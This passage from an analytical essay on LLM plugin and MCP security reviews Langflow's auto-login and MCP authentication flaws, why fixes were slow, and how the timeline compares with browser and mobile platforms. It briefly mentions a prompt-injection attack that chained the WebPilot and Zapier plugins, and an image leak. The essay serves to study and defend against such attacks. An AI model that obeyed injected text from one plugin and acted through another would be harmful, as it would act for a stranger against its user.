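Langflow is an open-source program for building agents and workflows, which it can offer to other applications as MCP tools. IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) of 2 July described a flaw in Langflow's automatic login, which was on by default. The flaw let anyone who could reach a Langflow server over the network obtain a superuser token valid for 365 days. A second *Security Bulletin* (2026) that day explained how an attacker could use the token with another flaw to run any code on the server. IBM told users to upgrade to version 1.10.1. In August, CISA added the combined attack to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

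On 21 August, IBM's *Security Bulletin* disclosed another vulnerability, this time in the code that checks MCP requests. Under the default setting of no authentication, that code did not require a key, so if a component called MCP Composer was enabled, Langflow treated a caller without credentials as the superuser. IBM called this an "incomplete fix of a prior remediation" and fixed it in version 1.11.2.

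IBM published a third set of Langflow flaws on 28 October, two of them critical. They affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) quotes IBM describing one as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". Another let an attacker without an account run code through the list of MCP tools. Automatic login was still on by default in 1.12.8, although a note in the code warned that it was only for development.

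Trent (2026) writes in *MCP as the New Attack Surface* that the earlier fixes had shortened the token's life but still let anyone get one by asking. Version 1.13.0, released on 22 October, turned automatic login off by default, 16 weeks after the July bulletins. Owners of servers that relied on it needed a password account before upgrading, or they might be locked out. That inconvenience may explain why the old default lasted so long, though IBM has not given a reason.

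Repairs continued after the new version came out. Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026) records another serious flaw, published on 3 December, that affects versions up to 1.13.0. An attacker needs an account to exploit it.

Langflow's developers responded to each report, but for months they kept the default that allowed the login attacks. They could have fixed it without any progress on prompt injection. One badly affected project cannot show how common such failures are, but four of the 41 fixes in the wider study failed, which suggests that Langflow is not unique.

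### Explanations for the gap

Companies have reason to release plugins early. A host with many plugins attracts users, who attract more developers, so a company that waits for a security design may start well behind. NIST's identity specialists described similar pressure on companies deploying agents. Anthropic's competitors adopted MCP quickly, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, since they also benefited from sharing one protocol. Pressure to launch also does not explain why a known flaw remains open months afterwards.

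AI coding tools may have made the problem worse by letting people without security training publish a working server within hours. *Exposed by Design* infers from the rapid turnover of servers that developers release them "at the pace of a weekend project". But turnover does not show who wrote the code, and professional developers made similar mistakes when linking ChatGPT plugins to accounts in 2023. A fair test would compare AI-written and hand-written servers of similar size and purpose, and would also count the flaws that AI helps developers find and fix.

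There is better evidence that compatibility with older versions slows improvement. In August 2025, five months after MCP introduced a new way to connect to remote servers, only 95 of 341 clients supported it, according to research cited in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026). The specification allows servers to support both old and new versions and sets no date for retiring the old ones. A server that refused older clients would lose users, but accepting them keeps older login rules in use. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that servers built in the first year probably rely on assumptions the specification has since abandoned.

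This is a common problem in software. Most programs that use popular Java libraries stay on one version. A few large operators accounted for much of the early adoption of TLS 1.3, which encrypts web traffic, and large hosts such as ChatGPT and Claude could have a similar influence on MCP if they set a date for refusing old versions.

Unclear responsibility also delays repairs, as it did in 2023 when a plugin company waited for a fix that it said only OpenAI could make. Responsibility for local MCP servers came into dispute in April 2026, when the company OX Security called the way hosts start them a systemic vulnerability. Forkast's *The Model Context Protocol Reaches a Security Inflection Point* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "by design" and said developers were responsible for checking inputs. The article is by an AI writer and misstates the number of servers audited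 in *Exposed by Design*, so it is weak evidence for the details of the dispute.

Both positions have some merit. A host has to start a program to use a local server, and whoever lets outside input into the command should check it. But thousands of developers use the protocol, and some are likely to forget that check. A safe default in the host would protect users when they do.

Rapid changes to MCP made research and guidance outdated. The protocol added support for batched requests in March 2025 and removed it in June, according to Model Context Protocol's *Spec feature lifecycle and deprecation*. The project had no formal policy for removing features until 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP. Zhou and colleagues found dynamic registration flaws in 96.6% of the servers they tested, and MCP's maintainers deprecated dynamic registration two months after the study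 appeared. This change also improved security, so freezing the protocol earlier would have preserved a weak method.

The maintainers are now slowing down releases. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) announced two releases a year, with no new features in the last two and a half months before each. Model Context Protocol has moved the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027. This gives developers a stable version to test, but a full response to a new attack on the design may now take longer.

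Compatibility and unclear responsibility are the best supported of these explanations, because specific delays can be traced to them. The effect of AI-written code is the least certain.

### How long browsers, phones and extensions took

Plugins may look less exceptional beside earlier platforms, some of which took much longer to gain protections that developers now expect.

| Platform | Start | A later protection | Years between |
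|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts in web browsers | 1995 | Site isolation in desktop Chrome, 2018 | 23 |
| iPhone apps | July 2008 | Permission to read contacts, September 2012 | 4 |
| Android apps | October 2008 | Permission requests during use, October 2015 | 7 |
| Chrome extensions | January 2010 | A format that bans code loaded from outside servers, January 2021 | 11 |

Plugins are less than four years old, so by this measure they are not late. The earlier companies also learned from experience what to protect. In February 2012 the public learned that the social network Path had uploaded iPhone users' address books, and later that year Apple began requiring apps to get permission to access contacts. Google later moved important Android permission requests from installation, when few people paid attention to them, to the moment an app needed access.

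MCP has benefited from use in the same way. Developers' experience with dynamic registration showed the maintainers what its replacement had to fix.

The comparison is less favourable to plugins when it starts with basic protections. Browsers have restricted scripts from reading other sites' pages since the mid-1990s. iPhone and Android apps ran in sandboxes from the beginning, and Chrome extensions had to declare permissions. Later measures closed gaps in boundaries that software already enforced. Hosts for LLM plugins can enforce boundaries around files, networks and accounts, but most still enforce none between a user's instructions and a stranger's text. Plugins therefore lack a basic protection of the kind earlier platforms had near the start, even though the whole process has not taken unusually long.

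### Whether a slower pace would have helped

More time before launch could have prevented many of the ordinary flaws, such as those in ChatGPT's account linking. Developers already knew how to require a login, run an untrusted program in a sandbox and keep an approved version from changing. But time alone would not have been enough. OpenAI initially decided not to fix the image leak, which is why it took eight months to begin.

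Prompt injection is different because nobody knew how to solve it when plugins launched. If OpenAI had waited for a general solution, it still would not have released them. CaMeL, a partial solution, appeared two years after the first plugins. Even a decade's delay would not guarantee an assistant that could read anything, act on it freely and never obey the wrong person.

A delay might also have slowed the research. Willison proposed the two-model design after OpenAI had announced plugins, and Iqbal and colleagues found conflicts between plugins by studying ones that companies had published. Researchers could have built their own test plugins, but they would have had to guess which combinations people would want and what developers would write in the descriptions.

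OpenAI could have kept some of those benefits with a narrower launch that blocked one plugin's output from triggering another, as Rehberger asked in 2023. That would have stopped his attack through WebPilot and Zapier, but users would have had to do without useful combinations of plugins until OpenAI could allow them safely.
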